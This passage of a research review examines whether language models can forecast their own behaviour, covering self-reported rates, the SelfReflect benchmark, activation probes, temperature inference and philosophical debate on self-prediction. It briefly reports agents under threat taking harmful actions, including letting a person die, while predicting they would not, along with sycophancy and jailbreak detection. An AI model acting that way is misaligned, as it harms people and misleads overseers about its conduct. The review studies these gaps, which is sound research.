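So a model's predictions about its behaviour can stay accurate even when that behaviour changes. But Guo and colleagues' explanations concern what the model does on a single prompt, where there is an answer to reuse. Their result doesn't show that a model could track its rate over a family of questions in the same way.

### From rates across prompts to the distribution on one prompt

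Blandfort and Pawar's main score is a correlation, so it measures whether a model can rank conditions. If the true rates are 10%, 20% and 30%, forecasts of 60%, 70% and 80% correlate perfectly with them but are each wrong by 50 percentage points. The methods differed much less in average error than in correlation. Self-reports were off by 25 points, item-based predictions about "you" by 23, the same predictions about AI agents by 24, and the average of other models' rates by 18.

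A correlation also can't show that a constant forecast is correct. GPT-5.5 never used a forbidden tool in any test condition and forecast that it never would, but Blandfort and Pawar had to drop the case because there was no variation to rank. The correct forecast isn't evidence of self-knowledge, since models that did use the tools gave the same reply.

Ranking conditions within one model also doesn't test whether a report changes when the model does. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) found that models fine-tuned into harmful behaviour described themselves as more harmful, and that their descriptions shifted back after further training to realign them. A model could show both shifts if its descriptions roughly tracked its overall harmfulness, even if they didn't predict which situations lead it to behave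 harmfully.

The rates usually differ from the model's distribution over answers to a single prompt. A model with a 50% sycophancy rate on law questions might give in every time on half of them and never on the rest, or it might give in half the time on each. Its answer to a given question is uncertain only in the second case. Asking each question once can't distinguish the two cases, and the model could forecast its overall rate well without knowing how its answers to each question are distributed.

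The evaluation of harmful acts by threatened agents comes closest to the single-prompt case, because each of its 24 conditions is one fixed scenario that the researchers ran 20 times. Models read the full scenario and still almost always predicted rates near 0%, although some real rates reached 85% in the scenario where the agent can let a person die. This failure is weak evidence of how well models forecast short, harmless answers, because the behaviour is extremely incriminating and comes at the end of a long response.

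The answers and the forecasts also came from separate conversations. A self-forecast requires this because, within a single session, a model can read its earlier self-report and act to match it, even if it could not have predicted how it would otherwise behave. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) reports that sycophancy looks well controlled when researchers ask about it and measure it in the same session, but that the agreement between self-reports and behaviour collapses across separate sessions.

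Given these differences, the positive results on short answers could still hold. Blandfort and Pawar tested this directly by training models in the style of Binder and colleagues on 30,000 examples about single responses. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy at predicting properties of its own responses rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, and Qwen3-30B's rose from 34.2% to 70.2%. The correlation for self-reported rates barely changed for Llama, from +0.18 to +0.19, and rose only from +0.13 to +0.20 for Qwen.

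The same models could therefore learn to predict a single response without learning their broader tendencies. This fits Blandfort and Pawar's hypothesis that no single forward pass contains a rate over many situations, though they didn't examine the models' activations to test it. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) examined activations and found that largely separate directions changed reported and actual risk-taking.

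There are also signs that reading a question makes a model begin to work out its own answer. In the development data, Blandfort and Pawar showed models the exact MMLU questions and asked how well a named model would do. The predictions correlated at +0.28 with the predicting model's own accuracy, but only at +0.21 with the named model's. This effect might explain some of the self-prediction advantage in Introspect-Bench. It gives a model useful information about itself, but the model doesn't seem to treat that information as specific to itself. The effect may also be fragile, because a related advantage on these questions mostly disappeared in the test data.

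Other evidence of self-specific information comes from individual cases. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that other models predicted a model's behaviour better from its own explanations than from explanations written by models from different families. The observer in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* was also better than outside models at detecting behaviour such as sycophancy in a transcript. Its average AUROC (the chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one) was 0.91. Two larger models trained on the same data reached 0.68 and 0.65, but an outside model without that training reached 0.83, so the observer's real lead is probably smaller than the comparison with the trained models suggests. Unlike a model forecasting its own behaviour, the observer can also use internal states from the answer it is judging.

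Part of the observer's training is closer to the missing test. The researchers showed it a conversation and an edit to the prompt, then asked how often the assistant would show a certain behaviour on the edited version. They based its reward on the squared error between its stated percentage and the rate in ten sampled answers. This trains the observer to forecast a rate for one fixed prompt, but it has help, because the question includes the measured rate on the original prompt. To find out whether such forecasts rely on self-knowledge, researchers would need to compare them with forecasts about AI assistants in general, on harmless behaviours where models differ.

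## What a model can say about its range of answers, and what its activations contain

A model can forecast one behaviour with a single number. Open questions are harder because a full self-forecast must list the model's possible answers and how often it would give each one. Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2026) tested in *SelfReflect* whether 20 models could write such a description as a single text.

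Kirchhof and colleagues use the example of asking a model for the main city of France. Over many calls, the model might mostly answer Paris and occasionally Toulouse or Marseille. A good description would put Paris at about 75% and name the other two cities. They phrase this as "I'm 75% sure", which sounds like confidence in a fact, but they explain in a footnote that they always mean the answers the model could give if sampled repeatedly, so their target is the model's actual output distribution.

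### Scoring a description by filling in blanks

It isn't obvious how to compare one text with a whole set of texts. Kirchhof and colleagues start from the idea that a perfect description is exactly as useful as a large sample of answers for predicting the model's next answer. They turn this into a fill-in-the-blank task:

1. They ask the model the question 50 times at temperature 1 and keep the answers.
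2. They draw a fresh answer, such as "The first Australian Prime Minister Edmund Barton was elected in 1901", and blank out one word, in this case "Barton".
3. A second model, the judge, reads the description and assigns a probability to each word that could fill the blank.
4. The judge does this again after reading the 50 answers instead of the description.
5. They measure the distance between the judge's two sets of probabilities.

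In symbols, the score is the average of

$$W_1\big(p_J(B_i \mid q, s, B_{-i}),\ p_J(B_i \mid q, a, B_{-i})\big)$$

where $q$ is the question, $s$ the description, $a$ the 50 answers, $B_i$ the missing word and $B_{-i}$ the rest of the fresh answer. $W_1$ is the 1-Wasserstein distance, the least amount of probability one would have to move, weighted by how far it moves, to turn one distribution into the other. If all pairs of different words count as equally far apart, this is the same as total variation distance. In the paper's illustration, the judge gives "Barton" 70% and "Deakin" 28% after reading the description, and 78% and 18% after reading the answers, so the distance is about 0.10.

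The average covers 1,000 questions from each of three sets (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and the harder SimpleQA), 50 fresh answers to each question, and every word in those answers except very common ones. The judge is Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. Kirchhof and colleagues flatten its probabilities with a temperature of 5 before comparing them, because instruction-tuned judges otherwise put too much probability on a single word.

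They checked the score in three ways. First, they had Gemini 2.0 Flash write good descriptions from the sampled answers, along with worse versions. The good description scored better in 98.8% of pairs when the worse version contained wrong facts, and in 93.2% when the worse version was accurate but left out some possibilities and details. A language model asked to grade the descriptions directly got only 47% of the pairs with omissions right. Descriptions with percentages scored better than plain "either A or B" lists in 80% of pairs.

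The second check used multiple-choice questions, where researchers can calculate the distance between the stated and actual percentages exactly. The score's rank correlation with that distance was 0.65 on individual questions and 1.00 for averages over the whole set. In the third check, people chose between pairs of descriptions. The score matched the majority choice almost as well as individual raters matched each other (0.69 against 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement). The score therefore ranks methods well over thousands of questions, but it is a noisy measure of whether the percentages in one description are right.

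### Written descriptions do no better than a single answer

Kirchhof and colleagues compared several ways of producing a description of a model's possible answers. In one, they prompted the model to summarize all possible answers and to mark some as more likely with phrases such as "could also be". In another, they had it reason about the possibilities first. The baseline was the model's answer at temperature 0, which mentioned no alternatives. In the last method, they asked the model the question 10 or 20 times in separate calls, then gave it those answers to summarize.

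The table shows the scores for five of the models, multiplied by 1,000. Lower is better.

| Model | Questions where it always gives the same answer | Top answer only | Plain prompt | Chain of thought | Summary of 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 17% | 94 | 94 | 92 | 87 |
| Phi 4 14B | 36% | 92 | 92 | 93 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 50% | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63% | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
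| Gemma 3 27B | 71% | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |

The scores have no natural scale, so differences between them are hard to interpret without a reference point. On a separate set of questions, human-written descriptions of Qwen2.5 72B's answers scored 90, and the model's own summaries of its samples scored 88. When the model can read samples of its answers, it describes them about as well as people do.

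Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that no method without sampling beats the top answer. That is slightly too strong, because three of the smaller models beat it by one or two points, though none of the larger models did. Chain of thought often made the descriptions worse.

Models trained for long reasoning did no better. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3 32B scored 96, compared with 93 for its top answer and 85 for a summary of 20 samples. QwQ 32B and a distilled version of DeepSeek R1 scored 105 and 108, compared with 96 for the top answer. Kirchhof and colleagues couldn't turn off reasoning in these last two models, so they sampled the answers from a related model, Qwen2.5 32B Instruct. Those two scores therefore don't really measure self-knowledge. Qwen3 was describing the answers it gives without reasoning, which may differ from those it gives with reasoning.

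Reasoning does seem to help models state how confident they are that an answer is right, which is a different task from predicting how often they would give that answer. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, found that DeepSeek R1-32B was regularly overconfident when it answered a question and then stated its confidence. Forcing it to write a long chain of thought before the final answer greatly improved its confidence estimates. They suggest that the long reasoning lets the model explore its possible answers, much as repeated sampling would.

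### Why the top answer is a strong baseline

If a model gives the same answer every time, that answer alone is a perfect description of its output, and adding any alternative makes the description worse. Qwen2.5 72B did this on half of the questions. When the answers vary, listing the right alternatives helps only if their weights are roughly right. Suppose a model gives three answers with frequencies of 80%, 10% and 10%. Naming only the first implies a frequency of 100%, which is off by a total variation distance of 0.20. A description that names all three but puts them at 50%, 30% and 20% is off by 0.30.

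Unanimous questions explain only part of the result. On SimpleQA, Qwen2.5 72B always gave the same answer to only 18% of the questions, and its descriptions didn't capture the variation in the rest. Its top answer scored 95, compared with 99 for the plain prompt, 100 for chain of thought, and 87 for a summary of 20 samples.

To see what went wrong, Kirchhof and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash label 500 questions from each set. It judged whether Qwen2.5 72B's sampled answers essentially agreed, and whether its chain-of-thought description named more than one possible answer. Their counts give the following rates of hedging:

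| Question set | Descriptions that hedge when the answers agree | Descriptions that hedge when the answers vary |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 58% | 81% |
| Natural Questions | 71% | 80% |
| SimpleQA | 91% | 88% |
| All three | 67% | 85% |

Kirchhof and colleagues describe hedging as nearly independent of whether the answers vary. The two are modestly linked when the question sets are pooled, but this is partly because SimpleQA has both more hedging and more varied answers. Within SimpleQA, there is no link. The model's hedging seems to reflect how hard a type of question is, but not which questions of that type it would answer differently each time. On TriviaQA, its hedging matches the variation in its answers somewhat better.

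The alternatives in the descriptions can also be wrong. In ten sampled answers about when the Colombian municipality of Valdivia was founded, the model gave ten different dates, ranging from 1616 to 1886. Its description offered two dates, both in 1679 and neither among the ten. Ten samples from such a wide spread can't show that the model would never give those two dates, but the description implies a much narrower range than the answers covered.

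### The prompt asked about the question, not the model

These results should be read in light of the prompts, which ask for "all possible answers to this question" and never mention what the model would say over repeated calls. For example, when asked for the year of the artist Tatsuo Miyajima's first solo exhibition, Qwen2.5 72B answered 1988 in all ten samples shown, but its description gave 1988 as most likely and 1986 as possible. The samples don't support including 1986 in a forecast of the model's answers, but the description may be sensible as a statement about the exhibition, like the hedged birth date in Wagner and Abend's example.

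The descriptions contained the correct answer slightly more often than the top answer did. On Natural Questions, an automated grader found it in 71.3% of top answers, 74.1% of chain-of-thought descriptions and 76.0% of summaries of samples. The extra possibilities are therefore somewhat useful to a user who wants the correct answer, even though they don't match the range of answers the model gives.

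The experiment therefore shows that a model's list of possible answers is a poor substitute for a self-forecast. Researchers didn't test how well the same models would answer the question, "If 50 people asked you this in separate conversations, what answers would they get, and how often?" This version would be worth running because wording matters so much in other experiments.

Fine-tuning gave little improvement. Kirchhof and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on 10,000 good summaries, written from sampled answers to Natural Questions. After 20 passes through the data, its score (lower is better) fell from 93 to 87 on the training questions, but only from 94 to 93 on new questions from the same dataset, and it rose from 95 to 98 on TriviaQA. The model had apparently memorized particular summaries. Binder and colleagues had more success, but their models only had to predict one short property at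 a time, whereas a summary has to include several answers and their relative weights.

The models can't reliably produce the right distribution without seeing the samples. This is unlikely to be because they can't put a distribution into words, since they can describe it well when given the samples.

### Reading the spread of answers from the activations

A model could fail to describe its range of answers for two reasons. It may not have worked out the range when it starts writing, so it has nothing to report. Or its activations may contain the range, but the model can't describe it. Researchers can look for this information with a *probe*, a small predictor that they train to read a quantity from a model's internal activations.

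For a one-token answer, the logits contain the full distribution. For a longer answer, the model draws the first token before it has computed probabilities for the later ones. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) studied this with numbers in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*. (Autoregression means generating a text one token at a time.) They gave Llama-2-7B a series of numbers ending in a comma and had it generate the next number. This model writes each digit as a separate token, so the size of a number may not be settled until the model has generated several digits.

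Piskorz and colleagues sampled 100 continuations of each series. They then trained small neural networks, called probes, on the model's hidden states at the final comma, taken from its last eight layers. The probes were trained to predict the mean and median of the 100 samples and the model's temperature-0 continuation. Each probe first estimates the order of magnitude and then the value at that scale. The combined training data contained about 66,000 artificial series, including waves, bell curves and random noise.

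The probes got the order of magnitude right more than 90% of the time. On series with values between −1 and 1, the probe for the mean had a mean squared error of 0.006, or a typical error of about 0.08. Using the series average as the prediction gave a mean squared error of 0.035, and using the last value gave 0.087. The probe for the temperature-0 continuation was less accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.015. Piskorz and colleagues suggest that this continuation is harder to read because it depends on the step-by-step generation and isn't a direct summary of the distribution.

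To recover the spread, they trained probes to predict seven *quantiles*, which are values that a given share of the samples fall below. For a quantile level $\tau$, a prediction $\hat{q}$ and a sample $y$, the training penalty is

$$\max\big(\tau(y-\hat{q}),\ (1-\tau)(\hat{q}-y)\big)$$

At $\tau = 0.95$, the penalty for a sample above the prediction is 19 times the penalty for one equally far below it. The average penalty is lowest when 95% of the samples fall below the prediction, so the probe learns the 95% quantile with no assumption about the distribution's shape.

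Two quantiles give an interval, and a good 90% interval should contain about 90% of the model's samples. Across the artificial datasets, the 90% intervals contained 90.5% to 91.3% of samples, and the 50% intervals contained 48.2% to 52.7%. These averages could look right even if the intervals were too wide for some series and too narrow for others. Piskorz and colleagues therefore also compared the width of the middle half of the distribution, as predicted by the probes, with its width in the model's samples, and found a strong correlation across series.

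This is good evidence that activations contain usable information about the distribution before the model writes any digits. It is weaker evidence that the information is specific to the model. Any competent forecaster will probably produce more varied continuations for a noisy series, and the hidden states also encode the series. The probe might therefore be predicting the spread from the noise in the input. Comparing the probe with the average and the last value of the series doesn't rule this out. A version of cross-prediction would test for this by training the same kind of probe on another model's activations for the same series and checking whether it predicts Llama's spread equally well.

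The probes' limited transfer to new data also suggests that they learned something about the series they trained on. When Piskorz and colleagues trained and tested on the same collection of real-world datasets, the 90% intervals contained 88.5% of samples. Coverage fell to 82.1% on datasets left out of training, and to 67.7% for a probe trained only on artificial series. The researchers think the decline is mainly due to the range of magnitudes in the real data, from thousandths to trillions.

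### Predicting the outcome of a chain of thought

Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, tested whether a probe could also predict the answer a model gives after writing an explanation, which takes more tokens than a number does. They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions from 27 classification datasets and recorded its final answers. They then trained a linear probe, which can only compute weighted sums of the activations, to predict those answers from the hidden state at the last token of each prompt, taken from layer 18 of 32.

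The probe did better than chance on all eight multiple-choice datasets, by varying margins. On ARC, a set of science exam questions, it matched the model's eventual answer 88% of the time. Ashok and May used separate validation questions to find a confidence threshold above which at least 90% of the probe's predictions were right, and had it abstain below that threshold. Across the multiple-choice datasets, the probe made a prediction on an average of 37% of questions.

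When the probe was confident, its prediction was used as the final answer and the model skipped the explanation. This reduced the number of forward passes by 65% on average over the 27 datasets, and accuracy never fell by more than 1.4 percentage points. Accuracy rose on several datasets because, when the probe mispredicted the model's answer, that answer tended to be wrong.

The same method worked for some other behaviours. For 83% of prompts in a set of malicious and harmless requests, the probe could predict with over 90% agreement whether the model would refuse. It could do so for only about 15% of questions in one set that included unanswerable ones. Expressions of low confidence were harder to predict, and the probe typically made a prediction in only about 4% of cases. The later conference version of *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* reports that a warning system built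 on such probes reduced jailbreaking (prompting a model to break its safety training) by 91%.

Probes did worse when the model's output was longer, which fits the earlier evidence that a model's answer is sometimes determined only during its reasoning. Probes can predict what a model will answer, but they failed to predict whether the answer would be wrong, which requires knowledge the model doesn't have.

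The main limitation for self-forecasts is that Ashok and May recorded only one outcome per prompt. Their results, like the sycophancy rates, can't show whether the model's answer to a given prompt varies. The study by Piskorz and colleagues is more relevant because it used 100 samples per prompt.

### Why the model may not be able to report what a probe can read

It is tempting to conclude that models have the information and just fail to report it. The probes don't establish this, for several reasons.

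Researchers have to train a probe on examples of what it should detect. Piskorz and colleagues trained theirs on sampled continuations of tens of thousands of series. Ashok and May often needed fewer than 1,000 examples, but each still paired an activation with the model's later behaviour. A model asked about its own answers has had no such training unless researchers provide it, as Binder and colleagues did.

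A probe may also compute a prediction that the model itself never makes. Suppose a hidden state encodes the numbers 17 and 24 because both appear in the prompt. A small neural network could learn to output 41 from that state even if the model never adds them. Ashok and May's linear probe is less able to do this than the neural networks of Piskorz and colleagues, but it can still use a weighted sum to combine several features of a prompt into such a prediction.

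Even if the model computes the quantity, the layers that produce its words may not use it. To find out, researchers would have to intervene, for example by altering the activations so that the probe reads a wider spread, then checking whether the model describes a wider range of answers. If the description didn't change, the information would be present but the report wouldn't depend on it. Lindsey's requirement that a report depend causally on the state it describes calls for this kind of evidence. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* finds separate directions for reported and actual risk-taking, which makes such a disconnect a realistic possibility.

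Finally, the probes read activations from the prompt the model is about to answer, whereas a model forecasting its own outputs would have to recreate the relevant state from a different prompt, perhaps by simulating itself.

The poor descriptions in *SelfReflect* are compatible with the successful probes, but the two results don't show that the models in *SelfReflect* had the information and failed to report it, because the studies used different models and very different questions. A more direct test would use SimpleQA, where Qwen2.5 72B hedged about equally often whether or not its answers varied. Researchers could train a probe on the model's activations to predict which questions get varied answers. If the probe succeeded on new questions and did better than a probe on another model's activations, Qwen's activations would contain information specific to Qwen that its descriptions leave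 out. If no probe succeeded, the activations probably wouldn't contain that information in any accessible form.

### Telling the sampling temperature

Sampling temperature also affects the output distribution, but the activations on the prompt contain no information about the temperature. For a given prompt, they are the same at temperature 0.5 as at temperature 2, so a probe trained on samples from one temperature would predict the same spread at any other.

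Text that a model has already written contains evidence of the temperature used to sample it. Suppose a text has 50 places where the model gives one token 70% and another 30%. The model would pick the less likely token about 8 times at temperature 0.5 and about 20 times at temperature 2, so it could tell the two settings apart by comparing the text with its own probabilities. An outside reader doesn't know those probabilities and would be at a disadvantage, which makes inferring the temperature a reasonable test of privileged self-access.

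Song and colleagues found that models mostly judged their temperature by the style of a sentence they had just written. The team ran two experiments with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the first, they varied both the style and the subject, asking for sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). They ran each prompt three times at each of 21 temperatures from 0 to 2. The subject affected the models' answers less than the style did, but three of the four models reported a high temperature more often for the fictional creatures than for elephants.

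The second experiment compared self-report with outside judgement. Song and colleagues kept the sentences written at temperatures of 0.5 or below and 1.5 or above, so the right answer was clear. They then had the sentences judged in three ways: by the model that wrote them, in the same conversation; by the same model in a new conversation; and by a different model. In the last two cases, the judge saw the sentence and was told what kind of sentence the prompt had requested.

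None of the three judges did better than chance. The important difference between the first two is that only the writer still had its stored internal states from producing the sentence, but those states didn't help. However, because all the judges failed and a single sentence may contain few places where the temperature makes a difference, the test is weak evidence about whether a model could detect its temperature from a longer text.

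Even knowing the current temperature might not be enough for a model to forecast its own answers. In *SelfReflect*, the standard instruction-tuned models gave their answers at temperature 1 but wrote their descriptions at temperature 0. A model that detected the temperature of its description and assumed its answers used the same setting would have forecast a single answer to every question. That forecast would have been correct at temperature 0 but wrong for many of the questions at temperature 1. The prompts didn't mention the setting, so the models had no way to know which distribution to describe.

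Researchers can avoid this by stating the temperature in the forecasting prompt, and they could also vary it as a test. For a one-token answer, the forecast should sharpen or flatten with the stated temperature as the answers do. When the model reasons first, the temperature affects the sampling of every reasoning token, so the stated temperature and the split between answers at temperature 1 aren't enough to calculate the new split.

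## Whether an agent can forecast a choice it is still making

In nearly all the experiments so far, the forecast and the answer came from separate conversations. An agent might also try to forecast a choice while still making it. Some philosophers think a rational agent can't do this, and one of them, Isaac Levi, coined the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction".

Suppose someone is deciding between red and white wine. A friend can put the chance of red at 70%, and the drinker could have done the same before starting to deliberate. The dispute is over whether the drinker can still assign probabilities while deliberating. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes two claims about this period. On the *weak thesis*, the drinker can't give either wine a probability of exactly 0 or 1. On the *strong thesis*, the drinker can't give either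 wine any probability, and so can't forecast the choice.

### The case for the strong thesis

Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, starts from how decision theory ranks acts. The value of an act $a$ is an average over its possible consequences:

$$U(a) = \sum_c P(c \mid a)\,V(c)$$

Here $V(c)$ is how much the agent values consequence $c$, and $P(c \mid a)$ is the probability of $c$ if the agent performs $a$. The agent picks the act with the highest value. The formula doesn't include the probability of $a$ itself, so a drinker who prefers red will order it whether the chance of ordering red was 5% or 95%. Nobody could work out that chance from the drinker's choices or preferences, and Spohn concludes that a model of decision-making should leave it out.

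The strong thesis also rules out probabilities for anything that depends on the choice. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, imagines choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, knowing that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he thought there was a 40% chance that she would worry, he would be committed to a 40% chance of choosing Iraq, so under the thesis he can't have a probability for her worrying. Spohn derives this kind of consequence himself and accepts it, while Hájek counts it against the thesis.

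Spohn's second argument is about betting. Decision theorists often measure a person's probability for an event by their *betting rate*, which is the fair price of a bet divided by its payout. Someone who thinks $45 is a fair price for a bet that pays $100 if it rains has a probability of 0.45 for rain.

This measure fails for bets on one's own acts. In Rabinowicz's reconstruction, act B is worth 4 units more than act A without a bet. If a bet costs 10 and pays 15 if the agent does A, the agent gains 5 by taking it and doing A, and so should do both. A bet that costs 4 and pays 6 has the same ratio of price to payout but gains the agent only 2, so the agent should refuse it and do B. The decision depends on the size of the gain, so no ratio of price to payout counts as fair.

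Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, reaches the strong thesis with a different argument. Suppose option *a* is worth 10 to an agent and *b* is worth 6, and someone offers a bet that pays 5 if the agent chooses *a*. The agent decides on the bet and the act together, so it has four options.

| Combined option | Value if the bet costs 4 | Value if the bet costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
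| Take the bet, choose *a* | 11 | 10 |
| Refuse the bet, choose *a* | 10 | 10 |
| Take the bet, choose *b* | 2 | 1 |
| Refuse the bet, choose *b* | 6 | 6 |

Even when the bet costs 5, the same as its payout, the agent loses nothing by taking it and choosing *a*. Its betting rate for *a* is therefore 1. If probabilities are betting rates, the agent is certain that it will choose *a*, and on Levi's version of the weak thesis, *b* was never available. The same reasoning applies to every choice, so an agent would never have an available option that it ought to reject. Levi thinks principles of rational choice are pointless if they never rule anything out, so he gives up the agent's probabilities for its own choices, though he doesn't call the result a contradiction.

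### Replies from Rabinowicz, Hájek and Joyce

Rabinowicz objects that an agent may be willing to take the bet together with *a* but not by itself. He compares this to a driver stuck behind a slow vehicle, who is willing to change lanes and accelerate but shouldn't accelerate if there is any doubt about changing lanes. Levi replies that his example leaves no room for such doubt, because taking the bet and choosing *a* is a single option, and an agent must be certain of carrying out an option it chooses. That seems a fair defence of the table, but it means the betting rate measures what the agent is prepared to do, not how strongly it expects to do it.

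Both critics conclude that probabilities aren't always betting rates. Hájek, for example, is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight. If he could win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would lie awake worrying, and his confidence would drop. The bet would interfere with the event, but he already had a probability for it before anyone offered the bet.

Rabinowicz also describes a bet that would avoid the interference. The agent agrees to a price without knowing whether the other party will make it buy the bet or sell it, so the agreement gives it no reason to favour either act. Suppose its probability for A is 0.7 and the bet pays 100 if it does A. At a price of 60, it expects to gain 10 as a buyer and lose 10 as a seller. At 70, it expects to break even in both roles. An agent that judges the deal by the worse role will accept only at 70, so the price it accepts reveals its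 probability. Rabinowicz admits that agents are rarely this uncertain about their role. He also notes that an agent following Levi's own rule for choosing under uncertainty would refuse the deal.

Rabinowicz disputes Spohn's claim that the probabilities an agent assigns to its own options play no role in its decision. He argues that they can save effort, since the agent can spend less time on an unattractive option that it will probably reject. These probabilities also explain why some deliberations don't settle. In a standard example called *Death in Damascus*, a man must choose which of two cities to be in, and Death, who predicts people well, is waiting in one of them. The more the man leans towards one city, the more likely it is that Death is there, which gives the man a reason to prefer the other. Spohn told Rabinowicz that this reasoning confuses decision theory with a theory of how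 people deliberate.

Hájek cites Brian Skyrms and Frank Arntzenius, who base theories of choice on such changing probabilities. An agent revises the probability of each option as it deliberates, and Arntzenius treats the final probabilities as its decision. If both cities in the Death example are otherwise equally good, the man has equal reason to choose either city only when he gives each a probability of 50%.

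Another argument for the strong thesis is that a deliberating agent has no evidence about what it will choose. Hájek replies that it usually has better evidence than an onlooker, because it knows its own past choices and can notice a slight inclination that nobody else can detect. He draws on the philosopher James Joyce, whose *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (2007) argues that an agent's beliefs about its immediate acts are closely tied to the causes of those acts, so by deciding, the agent can create evidence that outweighs outside evidence such as earlier correlations. For example, a drinker who has always ordered white wine can settle on red and have good reason to believe "I'll have red".

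A belief of this kind is reliable only if the act follows the decision. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) points out that a decision gives someone a view of their own future based on reasons for acting, whereas a prediction is based on evidence. For example, suppose neuroscientists put a chip in a volunteer's brain and say they will use it to send the volunteer for a walk at lunchtime. The volunteer predicts the walk without having decided to take it. This report uses "intended distribution" for what a decision supplies and reserves "self-forecast" for predictions.

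The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Spohn and Levi's best premise is that an agent never needs probabilities for its options in order to rank them. Hájek disputes this for some decision theories, but even if it is true, it follows only that an agent can choose without predicting its choice. Levi concedes that a deliberating agent could have such probabilities, though he calls them "a useless epiphenomenon" for deliberation. They could still be useful to someone else, such as a user who wants to know how a model will behave. The critics' best premise is that betting on one's own act changes one's reasons for performing it, which undermines both betting arguments.

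*Deliberation and Prediction* (2016) agrees that Hájek has refuted some of the arguments but says he overlooks the most plausible version of the view. Hájek does discuss one weaker version, which he attributes to Huw Price, in which a deliberating agent has probabilities for its options but doesn't let them guide its choice. This version would let an agent forecast its own choice, and Hájek regards it as a retreat from the strong thesis.

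### Deciding on a mix, then forecasting the result

One of Hájek's examples is a drinker who likes two wines equally and tosses a fair coin to choose between them. The drinker surely ought to assign a probability of ½ to choosing each wine. A defender of the strong thesis could answer that the drinker stopped deliberating on deciding to toss the coin, and that the coin's result is an ordinary event.

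The same answer applies to a mixed strategy. Suppose an agent decides to answer A with probability 0.70. The agent then only has to forecast how often A will actually come up, which depends on how it carries out the decision. Rabinowicz notes that even defenders of the strong thesis allow predictions about how a choice will be carried out. Game theorists make such predictions when they assume that a player's hand may "tremble". A player who intends to play A but slips 1% of the time should forecast A with probability 0.99, and Hájek points out that players are supposed to know the probabilities of their own slips.

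Spohn's text supports this division of the problem, because he says that an act is under an agent's complete control only relative to a particular model of the decision. A simple model can treat walking across town as an act and ignore possible obstacles. A model that tracks each step can't treat the whole walk as an act, because the agent may then have probabilities for completing it. When Jang and colleagues told gpt-4o to mix its answers 70/30, it gave 200 As, so "answer A with probability 0.70" was plainly not under its complete control. "Aim for 70/30" is a better candidate for the act, with the answer as its uncertain consequence.

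Levi's requirement that an agent be certain of carrying out its options has a similar effect. If gpt-4o knew about its execution error, it couldn't count producing a true 70/30 mix among its options, but it could still count attempting one. Arntzenius's theory fits this case less well because it identifies the mixed decision with the agent's final probabilities for its own acts. An agent that knows about its execution error needs one set of probabilities for the mix it has decided on and another for the mix it expects to produce.

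Forecasts of execution can also influence the decision. If an agent learns that aiming for 70/30 produces 100% A, it has a reason to aim for something else, which reopens the deliberation. It can avoid this circularity by making conditional forecasts, such as "If I aim for 70/30, I will answer A every time." The strong thesis applies only to unconditional probabilities, so Spohn and Levi have no objection to a list of conditional forecasts, one for each possible aim, which amounts to the agent's estimate of its own response curve. Decision and execution are harder to separate when an agent faces the same choice repeatedly and can't remember the earlier occasions, as in the puzzle of the absent-minded driver, because a forecast for the other occasions then applies to the current one too.

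### Forecasts that change what they forecast

The second problem is that people who learn of a forecast about themselves may behave differently because of it. This problem isn't specific to deliberation, and it affects outside observers' forecasts too. According to Jordan's *On the predictability of economic events* (1980), Grunberg and Modigliani asked in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) whether there is a public prediction that would prove correct if the people it concerns believed it. Herbert Simon asked the same question about election forecasts, also in 1954. Some voters may switch to the side that is ahead (a *bandwagon effect*), while others may switch to the side that is behind (an *underdog effect*).

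Suppose a candidate would get 55% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, so 55% is the correct forecast to make privately. Publishing a forecast above 50% lowers the candidate's share by a quarter of a point for each point above 50%, through the underdog effect. If a pollster publishes "55%", the candidate gets 53.75% and the forecast is wrong. If the pollster publishes "54%", the candidate loses one point and gets 54%, which makes 54% the correct public forecast.

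The same reasoning applies to one agent choosing between A and B. Let $f(s)$ be the probability that the agent chooses A after someone tells it, "You will choose A with probability $s$." This function differs from the response curve, which starts from a probability the agent is told to *use*. A forecast is self-consistent if announcing it leaves it true:

$$f(s) = s$$

Mathematicians call such a value a *fixed point* of $f$. The table shows two agents that both tend to defy the forecast.

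| Announced probability of A | Agent 1 chooses A with probability $1-s$ | Agent 2 chooses A exactly when $s$ is below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The only self-consistent forecast for Agent 1 is 0.5, but an observer could miss it by always announcing the last observed frequency. If the observer announces 0.9, sees the agent choose A 10% of the time, and then announces 0.1, the agent will choose A 90% of the time, and the forecasts could alternate forever. Averaging each announcement with the frequency that follows it would give 0.5 after one round.

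No forecast of Agent 2's choice can be correct. If the announced probability of choosing A is below 0.5, the agent always chooses A, so the forecast is too low. If it is 0.5 or higher, the agent never chooses A, so the forecast is too high. The smallest possible error is 0.5, which occurs when the forecast is 0.5.

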